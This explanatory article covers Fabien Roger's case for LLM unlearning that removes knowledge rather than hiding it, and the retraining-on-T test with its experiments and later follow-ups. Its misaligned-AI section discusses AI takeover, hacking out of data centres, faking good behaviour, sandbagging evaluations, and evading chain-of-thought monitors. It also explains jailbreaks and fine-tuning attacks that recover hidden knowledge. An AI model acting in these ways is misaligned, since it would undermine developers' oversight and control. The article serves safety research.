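# Removing Knowledge from a Language Model's Weights: Fabien Roger's Case

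## What Roger proposed, and what removing knowledge would prevent

On 14 October 2024 the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger published *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers discuss the risks of advanced AI. The post is about machine unlearning in large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows some piece of knowledge or ability. Roger proposed that unlearning research should aim to remove the knowledge from the model entirely, whereas earlier work had mostly tried only to make it hard to reach.

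Roger expected two benefits. People who want to use a model for harm, for instance to build a biological weapon, could not get the removed knowledge from it. And if a model ever worked against its own developers, it would have less knowledge to use against them. The experiments behind the post come from a paper released the same week, Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). Aghyad Deeb worked at Harvard University and in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Roger did his part of the work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, before joining the AI developer Anthropic.

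### What a model knows and what it will tell

An LLM consists of billions of numbers called weights. Developers first set them by pretraining, in which the model practises predicting the next word across an enormous body of text and absorbs much of what the text contains, from grammar and dates to virology and ways of breaking into computers. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of training on selected material that adjusts the same weights to fit the model for a task or a manner of answering.

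Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. It leaves the knowledge from pretraining in the weights, so people can still get at it. Some use jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round the refusals. Others, if they can alter the weights, fine-tune the model on a few examples until it answers. Developers have made jailbreaks harder but have not eliminated them. OpenAI's *path to astra*, a 2026 account of the safeguards on its model GPT-6 Astra, reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

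Unlearning researchers worked mostly on privacy and data deletion before they turned to safety, according to Barez, Fu and colleagues in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025). In *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (2024), Liu described the ideal as a model equivalent to one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, or at least one that "behaves like" it. Under the looser standard, a model could behave as if it had never seen a text but still hold the text's contents. Deeb and Roger recall an attempt to make a model forget the world of Harry Potter. Other researchers recovered information about that world in several ways, including by changing the format of the questions.

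### Hiding a fact and removing it

Suppose a developer wants a model to unlearn that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and afterwards the model answers that it doesn't know the year or gives a wrong one. The developer may have removed the fact, so that no trace of the year is left in the weights, or only hidden it, so that the year is still in the weights but is kept out of the answers. A user can't tell which by asking once.

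Deeb and Roger define removal by imagining that the fact had been otherwise. Picture a world in which the WHO dates from 1949, where developers train the same model on that world's text and then apply the same unlearning method. If the method removes the fact, the weights in the two worlds will not differ in any predictable way. They may differ by the ordinary randomness of training, but nobody could work out from them which year was the true one. Write Y for the right answer, θ for the weights after training and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. Removal then means

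I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess. General knowledge is enough to rule out a WHO that is a million years old, and no unlearning method should have to erase that. It is not enough to choose between 1948 and 1949.

Most tests of the time could not detect whether knowledge had been removed or only hidden. Some looked only at a model's answers, and others used probes, small classifiers that try to read a fact off the model's internal activity while it runs. Both can mislead. A method called RMU scrambles that activity when the prompt touches on hazardous subjects, so probes on RMU models do badly, yet jailbreaks still draw out the hazardous information. Deeb and Roger instead retrained unlearned models on some of the "forgotten" facts, and the models recovered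 at least 88% of their earlier accuracy on other, unrelated forgotten facts. The techniques of the day had changed what the model was disposed to say, as refusal training does, and Roger concluded that they were "much closer to refusal training than to information removal".

### Misuse, and who is asking

Pretraining leaves a model with facts that would help someone misuse it to make a weapon. Refusal training and hiding both leave those facts in the weights, so they protect only until somebody finds a prompt, or does a little fine-tuning, that gets past them. Developers cannot try every jailbreak in advance, and testing the ones they know can give them false confidence. RMU, for example, held up well against many automated attacks before other researchers broke it with prompts written by hand. If the facts are gone, developers no longer have to find every jailbreak before an attacker does,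 because a jailbreak can bring out only what is still in the model.

Deeb and Roger grant that safety doesn't strictly require removing dangerous knowledge. A model that kept the knowledge but never revealed it to anyone would be just as safe, and such a model could exist in principle. They object that, in practice, people who measure resistance to jailbreaks tend to overestimate it. Their disagreement with defenders of refusal training is therefore about how reliably that resistance can be measured. Someone who thought a laboratory could reliably certify a model against all jailbreaks would have little reason to want removal as a defence against misuse.

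Some misuse requires the same knowledge as legitimate use, so removing that knowledge would hinder both. Roger gives the example of a developer who wants a model to help students with capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into practice systems, but not to help criminals break into real ones. He doubts that any method can block only the criminals, because it is so hard to know whether a user's intentions are legitimate. Barez and colleagues add that much knowledge in cybersecurity and in the chemical, biological and nuclear fields has both beneficial and harmful uses, and that a model may combine individually harmless-looking pieces of information into something harmful. Removing enough knowledge to prevent this could seriously damage the beneficial uses.

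One reader of the post answered that this "sounds more like a security and authentication problem than an AI problem", so a company should find out who its users are and admit only the right ones. Roger replied that it would be great if security could solve the problem, but that for most deployments it can't. A company that offers a model to the public can almost never tell whether a Google account belongs to a student or a professional hacker, and when a company uses a model internally, its own insiders may misuse it. Roger wrote that this is why AI laboratories rely on monitoring accounts and training models to refuse, a defence that he too considered far from bulletproof.

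Since then OpenAI has built much of what the commenter seems to have had in mind. OpenAI says it applies a stricter refusal standard to accounts it judges to be higher risk. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, it also keeps a version that refuses less on cybersecurity for approved security users, whom it monitors, in a programme called Daybreak, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). So the commenter was right that vetting can do more than Roger's reply suggested. But on this description, the difference between the versions is how readily they refuse, so a stranger who jailbreaks the public version might still reach the knowledge behind the refusal. Removal could make vetting work better, because the public model could then lack knowledge that only approved users need.

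### Misaligned AI, and what it should not know

Most of Roger's case concerns misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. If capable enough, such a system might try to seize power from people. Roger argues that removing knowledge would make a takeover harder for it. He does not claim that this would improve the system's goals.

Roger gives three examples. An AI can hardly threaten people with biological weapons if it knows nothing about biology. It will struggle to hack its way out of a data centre if 90% of the software vulnerabilities it knows of are fake and it can't tell which, because trying a fake one would probably give it away. This example assumes the developer has planted false facts, which is one of several possible ways to remove knowledge. Finally, an AI will plan badly if it has never read descriptions of how an AI might take over and doesn't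 know what people outside the laboratory are doing or what countermeasures exist. It also might not know which of its thoughts humans can read.

What should go, in Roger's view, depends on how easily an AI could work the knowledge out again.

| What to remove | Could an AI rediscover it? | AIs that would keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, virology in particular | Very hard from scratch | None named |
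| Most facts about the AI's own situation, such as who runs the laboratory and where it stands geopolitically | Very hard from scratch | None named |
| What a misaligned AI could do to gain power, and why it might fake good behaviour | Probably, with enough thinking time | AIs that work on these dangers, for example in conceptual alignment research |
| Known classes of software vulnerability | Probably, with enough thinking time | AIs that work on cybersecurity |
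| Known persuasion strategies | Probably, with enough thinking time | AIs that work on defences against persuasion |
| Known jailbreaks | Probably, with enough thinking time | AIs that work on making monitors resistant to jailbreaks |

Knowledge of virology and of the laboratory's circumstances comes from observation, so an AI can't work out the measured properties of a virus or the name of a chief executive by reasoning alone. Roger therefore expects removing this knowledge to help even against AIs that are very good at opaque reasoning, which happens inside the network and leaves nothing for a person to read.

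Takeover plans, software flaws and persuasion are different, because a clever enough system could work them out by itself. Here Roger relies on the fact that current models do their long reasoning in writing, in a chain of thought that a person or a second AI can monitor. A model that has memorised a class of software flaw may use it without writing anything revealing, but a model without that knowledge must derive it through long written reasoning that the monitor can read. Removal therefore makes monitoring easier, but is not very useful without it. Because the approach relies on monitoring, it also matters what a model has read about its monitors, and experiments in 2026 found that training text about monitoring changes how models behave under it.

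Roger thinks the same approach can work for most skills as well as for facts, because skills depend on knowledge. This matters for persuasion, which may seem more like a skill than a body of fact. To write Python code, a model must know Python's syntax, and to write a recursive function (one that calls itself), it must know certain patterns. He acknowledges that plain facts are often the easiest to test for.

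Roger wants several variants of one model because of the exemptions in the table. A developer with good removal techniques would train a model once and then produce versions with different sets of knowledge removed. If removal proved too hard, the developer could instead start with a minimal base model that lacks all the specialised knowledge and build up its abilities in chosen fields. Either way, most copies of the AI would do their work without knowing virology or takeover strategies. An exempt copy, such as an AI that researches how misaligned systems might deceive people, needs some other safeguard because it has the knowledge that Roger would keep from the others.

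Roger also values removal as a safety measure because developers can check whether it worked. He compares it with "coup probes", which are meant to detect when an AI is thinking about a takeover. Nobody has a real takeover attempt to test such a probe on, but testers can already check whether a model still knows virology.

### Facts in the prompt, and facts worked out again

Removing knowledge from a model's weights doesn't stop the model from learning from text in its context. If a user pastes a virology paper into the prompt, the model can read and use it. Roger concedes this and says that other measures, such as probes and monitoring, have to cover it. This limitation hardly matters for an amateur who doesn't know which facts to supply, but it matters a good deal for an AI that can search the web or exchange messages with a variant of itself that is exempt from removal.

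The other gap is rediscovery, which Roger expected to widen as AIs improve. It seemed narrow in 2024, when he remarked that current models could not have come up with recursive functions from scratch. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposed a way to measure it. A model would unlearn a known result and the paths that lead to it, then try to derive the result again using only basic axioms and tools. A proof checker or a hidden set of program tests would check its answer.

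In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on 20 classic computer science algorithms. They trained three small models, of 4 to 12 billion parameters, to stop disclosing an algorithm, then gave them programming problems that call for it, with 128 attempts at each level of help. For 9 of the 20 algorithms, no model ever succeeded without hints. Success depended on the algorithm's difficulty. All three models recovered Kadane's algorithm, a simple way to find the stretch of a list with the largest sum, in 83% to 98% of attempts, but none recovered Strassen's method for multiplying matrices.

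With step-by-step hints, however, two of the three models solved every algorithm at least once, and the largest got Strassen's method right in 88% of attempts. This supports Roger's concession that a model that cannot work out the missing idea can still use it once somebody supplies it in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues warn that their unlearning may not have removed everything and that some apparent reinventions may have been memories, so they treat the recovery rates as rough upper limits. For models of this size, the result favours Roger, because knowledge that depends on a hard idea did not come back by reasoning alone.

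Frontier models are far stronger, and the best evidence on them comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated company network with strong security controls. It had planted a weak route for models to find in an earlier, easier network, but it planted none in this one. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In findings quoted by Thesis9, the institute called the two successful models' work "original and experimental security research". Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had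 not seen before in its test networks.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. The institute had switched off their cybersecurity safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. But they had no internet connection, so they could not look anything up. In an earlier outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the same GPT-6 Astra had consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities but failed to break into fully hardened targets. The two results may not conflict, since a network without defenders is easier to attack than a defended one.

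These models still had all the security knowledge they had gained in pretraining, so their success on the network does not show that a model without that knowledge could rebuild it. But they did the kind of work that rebuilding would take. A model that tests its own hypotheses about an unfamiliar system might well find a class of flaw it had never read about. Cost would not be an obstacle, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168, according to Constantin. Roger's entry on software vulnerabilities is therefore less convincing than it was in 2024. What remains of it depends on the monitor, which would at least have a lot of material to examine, since the median run lasted 15.4 hours. The test did not cover virology or the laboratory's own affairs, where a model that can experiment only on a computer has much less evidence to work from.

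Roger expected removing knowledge to help when AIs first become both very useful and very dangerous, especially if they get there without a radical change in how they work. He expected that it would not reduce the risk of takeover by radically superintelligent AI, because such a system could rediscover whatever its developers had removed.

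## How to test whether the knowledge is gone

Roger values removal partly because developers can check it, which requires a test that distinguishes a missing fact from a hidden one. The definition above, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, is not enough, because nobody can calculate the mutual information directly for a real model. Developers would need the weights from both imagined worlds, the one where the WHO dates from 1948 and the one where it dates from 1949, but they can train only in the real world. Deeb and Roger therefore estimate the mutual information indirectly, by having an attacker try to recover the answers.

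### Retraining on some facts to find others

Their test, retraining on T (RTT), has five steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could guess from one another.
2. Split them at random into two parts, T and V.
3. Apply the unlearning method to both parts.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the correct answers to T.
5. Measure its accuracy on V.

Suppose T includes the fact that the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980, and V includes the fact that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. A model can't infer the second fact from the first. If fine-tuning on T raises the model's accuracy on V well above chance, the facts in V must already have been in the weights.

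Retraining can have this effect because a method may hide facts through one general change, such as a tendency to answer any question about a date incorrectly. Fine-tuning on T trains the model to answer such questions correctly again. Since the developer unlearned T and V together, undoing the change for T tends to undo it for V too. If the facts in V are really gone, the retrained model will still answer questions about them, but its answers will only be guesses.

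The test works only if the facts are independent. If T had included the death of the dictator Francisco Franco in 1975, a model that knew Juan Carlos succeeded him could have worked out the year he took the throne, so a correct answer would not show that the year was still in its weights. Deeb and Roger therefore require that training on T not raise accuracy on V in a model that never knew either part.

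They write the developer's goal as a contest with an attacker:

U* = argmin_U max_Attack E_(V,T)∼splits [ Accuracy_V ( Attack_T ( U_(T∪V)(θ) ) ) ]

The innermost term, U_(T∪V)(θ), is the model after unlearning on both T and V. The attacker has this model and the facts in T, and picks the attack that gives the highest accuracy on V. E averages that accuracy over random splits of the facts, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky split. The best unlearning method, U*, is the one that makes this average lowest.

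RTT is only one of the attacks that the formula allows. High accuracy on V after RTT shows that the weights still contain the facts. Accuracy near chance is weaker evidence that the facts are gone, because a better attack might recover them. Deeb and Roger say only that the mutual information is "probably low" in that case.

### What RTT adds to other tests

Direct questions can miss a fact that is still stored in the weights, and so can probes if the fact doesn't show up in the model's activations. If one jailbreak fails to recover the fact, another may still succeed. RTT uses fine-tuning to search for a change to the weights that makes the model answer, so the attacker doesn't need to find a clever prompt.

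The closest earlier test is relearning time, which counts the fine-tuning steps a model needs to regain its accuracy on the forget set. Quick recovery suggests that the knowledge was never removed. But the tester trains the model on the same material the developer tried to remove, so some of the recovery may be new learning. To interpret the count, the tester also needs to know how many steps a model never trained on the material would need, and pretraining such a model is very expensive. Some methods also slow fine-tuning without removing any knowledge, which would improve their score. RTT avoids reteaching the material because the tester never trains on V.

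Privacy researchers use membership inference attacks to estimate whether a particular document was in the training data. Deeb and Roger consider this the wrong test for misuse risk, because a model may have learned how to make a weapon from many documents, and an attacker can use that knowledge whichever documents it came from.

RTT also helps address Roger's worry about misaligned AI. A misaligned model might deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging) to keep dangerous knowledge. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* argues that RTT should be fairly robust to this because T and V come from the same pool of questions, so training the model to answer questions from T truthfully should also make it answer questions from V truthfully.

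### The experiment

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and found similar results with other models. They used four datasets, each with a retain set to check whether unlearning damaged other knowledge.

| Dataset | Contents | Example | Where the model learned it | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century | Pac-Man came out in 1980 | Pretraining | FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages |
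| MMLU | Exam questions on many subjects | The moving-coil circuit of a dynamometer wattmeter should have high resistance | Pretraining | Subjects absent from T and V |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions related to weapons and attacks | Linux's seccomp mode restricts the system calls a process can make | Pretraining | FineWeb-Edu |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people with random birth years | Aidan Li, born in 1965 | Fine-tuning by Deeb and Roger | Some MMLU subjects |

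Much of the preparation went into keeping the facts independent. For MMLU, Deeb and Roger grouped the subjects into ten categories with little in common and put whole categories into T or V. WMDP needed more work. Two of its questions ask, in slightly different words, what "grunts" are in a hacking tool called Covenant, so a model trained on one would know the answer to the other. Other questions test a skill, such as predicting a program's output, so training on some would help a model answer the others. Deeb and Roger removed both kinds with automatic filters so strict that most of the discarded questions could probably have been kept safely. That left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions.

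Each dataset had five parts of 157 facts. Four parts (628 facts) made up T, and the fifth was V. Deeb and Roger ran RTT twice with different choices of V and averaged the results. To make the attack strong, they tried six learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights), trained for six passes through T and kept the best accuracy on V.

They tested three unlearning methods:

- **Gradient Difference (GD)** reverses ordinary training on the forget set. Training normally lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts a text. GD instead minimises −Loss_forget + α × Loss_retain, which raises the loss on the forget set and keeps it low on the retain set. A smaller α makes the unlearning stronger.
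- **RMU**, which scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous prompts, does so only in some of its layers and tries to leave the activity on harmless prompts as it was.
- **Random Incorrect Answer (RIA)** trains the model on wrong answers. The question about Juan Carlos offered 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, so the model trains on sentences that give each of the three wrong years. This is the simplest version of Roger's idea of planting false facts.

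An unlearning method could reach zero accuracy by wrecking the model, so the main comparison used only settings that lowered accuracy on the retain set by at most 5% of its original value. A method that removes a fact should also remove it whatever the wording of the question, so Deeb and Roger changed the format between unlearning and testing. They unlearned on plain sentences, which the language model GPT-4o had written from the questions, but retrained and tested on multiple-choice questions.

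RMU and GD lowered accuracy on the forget set substantially, and RIA lowered it less. After RTT, accuracy returned close to its original level for all three methods on the three datasets of pretrained facts. Deeb and Roger summarised this with the recovery rate:

recovery rate = A_unlearned ÷ A_original

Here A is the share of V that a model gets right after RTT. Deeb and Roger also retrained the original model, so any benefit from practising the question format raises both models' scores. Every recovery rate for pretrained facts was at least 88%.

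The 5% limit doesn't explain the failure. When Deeb and Roger made RMU strong enough on the Years dataset to reduce retained accuracy to 25%, the level expected from guessing, RTT still recovered most of the forgotten years. It often did so even when they set RMU to preserve nothing. A mistake in their own version of RMU is also an unlikely explanation, since RTT recovered most of the lost accuracy in a model that RMU's inventors had released.

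The text used for unlearning made some difference. GD worked best when unlearning, retraining and testing all used multiple-choice questions and the training concentrated on the answer. RMU did better than GD when the unlearning text covered the right subject but did not necessarily contain the tested facts, which suggests that RMU's effect spreads more widely. Neither result changed the main finding about the 2024 methods.

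### Reading a recovery rate

A recovery rate can overstate how much knowledge came back, because a model can get multiple-choice questions right by guessing. In an invented example, the original model scores 80% on V after RTT and the unlearned model scores 72%, so the recovery rate is 72 ÷ 80, or 90%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the recovery rate to 47 ÷ 55, or 85%. Without this correction, a model that had lost every fact and only guessed would still have a recovery rate of 25 ÷ 80, or 31%.

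The adjustment does not overturn Deeb and Roger's result. If the original model scored 70%, subtracting guesses would lower their minimum recovery rate from 88% to 81%, which is still most of the knowledge. The adjustment matters more when recovery rates are low, since a rate of about 30% may mean that the model recovered none of the knowledge.

Small differences in accuracy can also be due to chance. Deeb and Roger estimate that, with two runs of 157 questions, the sampling uncertainty is up to about 5.5 percentage points for each accuracy. The eight-point gap in the example is therefore not much larger than chance could produce, and two methods with recovery rates of 90% and 95% might be equally bad at removing knowledge.

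### The mistake in Random Birthdays

Deeb and Roger originally reported that recovery exceeded 88% on all four datasets, including Random Birthdays. A reviewer for ICLR, a machine learning conference, then asked about duplicate names. Deeb and Roger checked the data and found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. They replaced the duplicates with unique names and reran the experiments.

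Recovery on that dataset fell below 35% for GD and RIA but stayed high for RMU. Since a model that only guesses has a recovery rate of at least 25%, GD and RIA appear to have removed most or all of the birthdays. It is not obvious why a few duplicates made so much difference.

Roger announced the mistake in a comment under his post, and the paper now includes a note about it. In the post itself, written before the correction, he says that "on all datasets, no technique comes close to halving the accuracy" after retraining. This is wrong for Random Birthdays but still holds for Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped, whose results did not change. Those three are the datasets that matter for Roger's argument, because a model learns about viruses and software flaws mainly in pretraining.

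Deeb and Roger also used the corrected dataset to check the test itself. They took a Llama 3 model that had never been exposed to the birthdays, trained it on T and measured its accuracy on V. The best result was 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so T contains little or no information about V. Some of the excess could come from keeping the best of many scores. They could not easily repeat this check on Years or WMDP-Deduped, because Llama 3 had already learned those facts in pretraining.

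### Why invented facts were easier to remove

The correction suggests that testing unlearning on invented facts may mislead researchers. Invented facts are convenient because researchers know exactly what the model has learned and when. TOFU, a well-known benchmark, fine-tunes a model on facts about 200 fictitious authors and then tests whether a method can make it forget them. If fine-tuned facts are unusually easy to remove, a method could do well on such a benchmark but fail to remove the knowledge developers want gone. Roger stressed that he had seen the effect in only one dataset, although it appeared consistently across several runs. Deeb and Roger now recommend testing removal on facts the model learned in pretraining.

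*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses RTT with Years and WMDP-Deduped and keeps the division into four parts for T and one for V. But facts taught by fine-tuning remain common in research on models that handle both images and text. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier benchmarks for such models, six of which rely on such facts.

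Chew and colleagues also give a reason why fine-tuned facts could be easier to remove. Before fine-tuning, the developer already had a model without them, so returning to its weights would remove the new facts and keep everything the model knew before. The developer has no such earlier version for facts from pretraining, which the model learned together with everything else. Chew and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, removing pretrained knowledge must also remove some other knowledge.

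Under Roger's comment, one reader asked whether the birthdays were so easy to remove because they were invented or because the model had learned them by fine-tuning, and whether they would be just as easy to unlearn if they were scattered through the pretraining text. Roger thought both might contribute but guessed that fine-tuning mattered more. Language models can memorise arbitrary material, such as phone numbers, from a few appearances in pretraining, so being arbitrary doesn't by itself stop a fact from being memorised. He knew of no experiment that compared the two explanations directly.

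Deeb and Roger also lean towards fine-tuning as the cause, citing *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain et al., 2024). Jain et al. found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little further training can bring a covered ability back. This could explain both halves of the RTT results. Birthdays learned by fine-tuning might sit in a thin layer that GD and RIA can remove. Unlearning is itself a kind of fine-tuning, so it might only put a wrapper over pretrained facts, which RTT then removes.

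Two experiments from 2026 are relevant to the question, but neither settles it. Chew and colleagues compared real faces and landmarks, which their models knew from pretraining, with invented ones they had added by fine-tuning. The invented knowledge collapsed in the first pass of unlearning, while the real knowledge faded much more slowly. This agrees with the Random Birthdays result, but again the invented facts were also the ones learned in fine-tuning.

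Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Unlearning*, came closer to separating the two causes by using only real facts that Llama 3.1 8B had already learned. They tried to remove facts about cities from the released model and from a copy they had first fine-tuned on the same facts. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct text. On well-known facts, one common method, gradient ascent, lowered the fine-tuned copy's score from 0.935 to 0.206. The same settings improved the released model's score from 0.766 to 0.918. Fine-tuning therefore changes how a model responds to unlearning even when the facts are real, which supports Roger's guess. But Borisiuk and colleagues did not run RTT, so the knowledge may still be in the fine-tuned copy's weights.

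Another reader thought the randomness of the birthdays explained the result. With no pattern to connect them, the model would have to memorise each one separately, which might make each easier to erase. The lack of a pattern might also keep retraining on some birthdays from restoring others, in which case the low recovery rate would be misleading. Roger found this plausible but thought it didn't fit the results for Years. The exact year of a historical event is also quite isolated from other facts, so those results should have fallen between the ones for Random Birthdays and the other datasets, but they resembled those for WMDP-Deduped and MMLU.

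After RMU, retraining on some of the birthdays brought back others from the same dataset, as it did in a separate stress test where Deeb and Roger had hidden birthdays on purpose. The low recovery after GD and RIA is therefore more likely to reflect what those methods did to the birthdays than a general inability of RTT to recover isolated facts.

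## What a passed or failed test shows

A model fails RTT when its accuracy on V recovers after retraining, which shows that the facts were still in its weights. A pass is less conclusive, because the retraining may have failed to recover facts that are still there. Deeb and Roger therefore treat a pass as meeting a stricter standard than earlier tests set, but not as a guarantee that the facts are gone. The conclusions a developer can draw from a pass depend on which forms of hiding RTT can uncover.

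### Facts hidden one by one

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) hypothesizes that unlearning adds one shared mechanism that inhibits all the forgotten facts, which would explain why retraining on T recovers the facts in V. But a model might hide each fact separately. For example, it could withhold the birthdays of particular people and answer normally about everyone else. Undoing the change for one person might then not recover the other hidden birthdays.

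Deeb and Roger built a model that hides facts selectively, to see whether RTT would still work. To be certain that the knowledge was still there, they taught the model the random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. Then they froze those layers and ran GD on the second half alone. Their retain set consisted of other invented people's birthdays, which pushed the model to hide particular birthdays rather than the whole subject.

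They needed many attempts to get such a model. The best version scored 35% on the birthdays it was supposed to forget and 82% on those it was supposed to keep. RTT then raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%, quickly and without repeated tries.

A recovery rate somewhat below 100% is weak evidence of even partial removal. In this experiment, accuracy returned to only 83%, not 98%, even though the first half of the layers still held everything it had learned. GD had most likely damaged the second half's handling of birthdays in general, since the birthdays the model was meant to keep ended up at about the same accuracy. A tester who didn't know the model's history might have concluded that GD had removed the facts behind the missing 15 points.

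In the stress test, all the birthdays were hidden in the same half of the model's layers and in one round of training, so the test doesn't cover methods that hide each fact in a separate part of the model, for example in different layers. Deeb and Roger expect that RTT may fail against such methods. A developer could aim for something close to this with the method in the Layered Unlearning paper, which works through the forget set in stages to create separate inhibiting mechanisms for different parts of it. A random split gives RTT some protection, because T would then contain facts from every part and retraining would work against every mechanism. This protection weakens as the parts shrink towards single facts. It is also weaker for MMLU, where whole categories of questions go into either T or V.

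### Models that resist retraining

A model can also pass because the retraining went badly. RepNoise, for example, tries to make a model hard to fine-tune by adding noise to its internal representations of harmful material. Deeb and Roger obtained a model from RepNoise's inventors and split the harmful dataset into parts with little overlap. They then ran RTT with more learning rates and training lengths than they had used elsewhere. With the right settings, the RepNoise model did as well as the original model did after fine-tuning. A tester who had tried only the wrong settings might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Another such method, TAR, resists ordinary fine-tuning but not kinds that train only a small number of weights, as its inventors reported.

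A thorough search costs money, and Deeb and Roger list expense as one of the test's limitations. Their standard version takes 12 rounds of fine-tuning for every unlearned model, while an ordinary benchmark needs none. Looking for attacks other than RTT takes even more work. A developer who limits the search to save money is more likely to pass a model that should have failed.

Roger doubts that resistance to fine-tuning will ever be much of an obstacle to attackers. In replies under his post, he called it hopeless against an attacker with full access to the weights and decent resources. He wrote that playing the attacker properly is laborious with jailbreaks, whereas even a little effort achieves a lot with fine-tuning, and developers find it much harder to patch individual fine-tuning attacks. He thinks this advantage for the attacker makes a test like RTT possible.

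He also described what would follow if he were wrong. A developer could train a model to recall hazardous knowledge only when the prompt contains a secret password. The knowledge would still be in the weights, but nobody without the password could get it out, even by retraining, so the model would pass RTT. If the developer then applied the same method without a password and the model passed again, Roger would still fear that the knowledge was there.

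### Could retraining fill a real gap?

One reader of the post worried about the opposite error, that RTT might fail a model that had truly lost its knowledge. Suppose a "magical scalpel" removed everything about Harry Potter from a model. The model's remaining knowledge might have a gap of exactly that shape, and a little retraining on Harry Potter text might then restore everything that was removed. The reader suggested that developers might have to fill such gaps with invented material.

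Roger doubted that this makes the test too strict. If a little fine-tuning can recover the facts from the gap, someone who wants to misuse the model might do the same, and a misaligned model might detect the gap and infer the facts from it. He thought much would depend on how the developer made the gap. As a crude example, he imagined a tool that replaces every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite. An attacker who noticed the pattern could recover the truth by reversing the answers.

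Under the definition of removal, Roger's reply is stronger than he made it. Suppose the tool swaps the years in a question about whether the WHO was founded in 1948 or 1949. The model then gives the wrong year every time, but anyone who knows about the swap can infer the right one. If the two years were equally likely a priori, the weights still carry one bit of information about Y, as they did before the swap. RIA has a similar weakness in principle, because the right answer is the only option it has not reinforced.

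The reader's objection holds for facts that support one another, which makes such facts unsuitable for RTT. The characters and events of a novel are connected, so retraining on half of the Harry Potter facts could help a model guess the other half even if it had never been trained on the books. When the facts are independent, T contains nothing that would help the model guess the others. The practical risk is that a tester misjudges their independence or makes a mistake in the data, as with the duplicate names in Random Birthdays.

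Retraining on text unrelated to the removed subject also answers the objection, because such text can't reteach that subject. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned a model treated with RMU on just ten unrelated examples and recovered most of its hazardous abilities.

A LessWrong post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, similarly raised accuracy on WMDP for five of six unlearning methods. For GD, accuracy on MMLU also rose, so the model may simply have become better at answering questions. When the researchers examined the recovered answers, only 40% to 47% looked genuine, and the rest came with contradictory reasoning or broken text. Multiple-choice accuracy can thus overstate how much usable knowledge has returned. The methods that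 failed RTT still failed, but a recovery rate of 88% does not necessarily mean that the model can explain or apply 88% of what it once knew.

### Skills, and safety without removal

RTT does not work for skills, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge, because practice on T would also improve a model's performance on V. Roger therefore offers no comparable test for his wider hope that developers can take away skills by removing the knowledge behind them. The results for facts may also not carry over to skills. One reader noted that researchers who study the inner workings of networks think models store unconnected facts in different circuits from skills, so the two may respond differently to unlearning.

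Safety does not strictly require removal, so Deeb and Roger allow that later work may find a looser standard that still gives strong enough guarantees. An obvious candidate is that nobody can extract the knowledge by prompting, but common unlearning methods do badly by that standard too. An LLM normally picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time, but many tests record only its most probable answer. *Leak@k* measures how likely forgotten information is to reappear when a model answers k times with this normal randomness. Almost all existing methods failed on three benchmarks, including TOFU and WMDP, even though the tests used no retraining or special prompts.

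In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested unlearning with prompts designed to extract the forgotten facts. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes the study for general readers. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on TOFU's invented authors, then tried to make it forget two of them using four unlearning methods, including RMU. Several methods scored above 0.91, which counts as strong forgetting, on a standard measure that compares the unlearned model with one never trained on those two authors.

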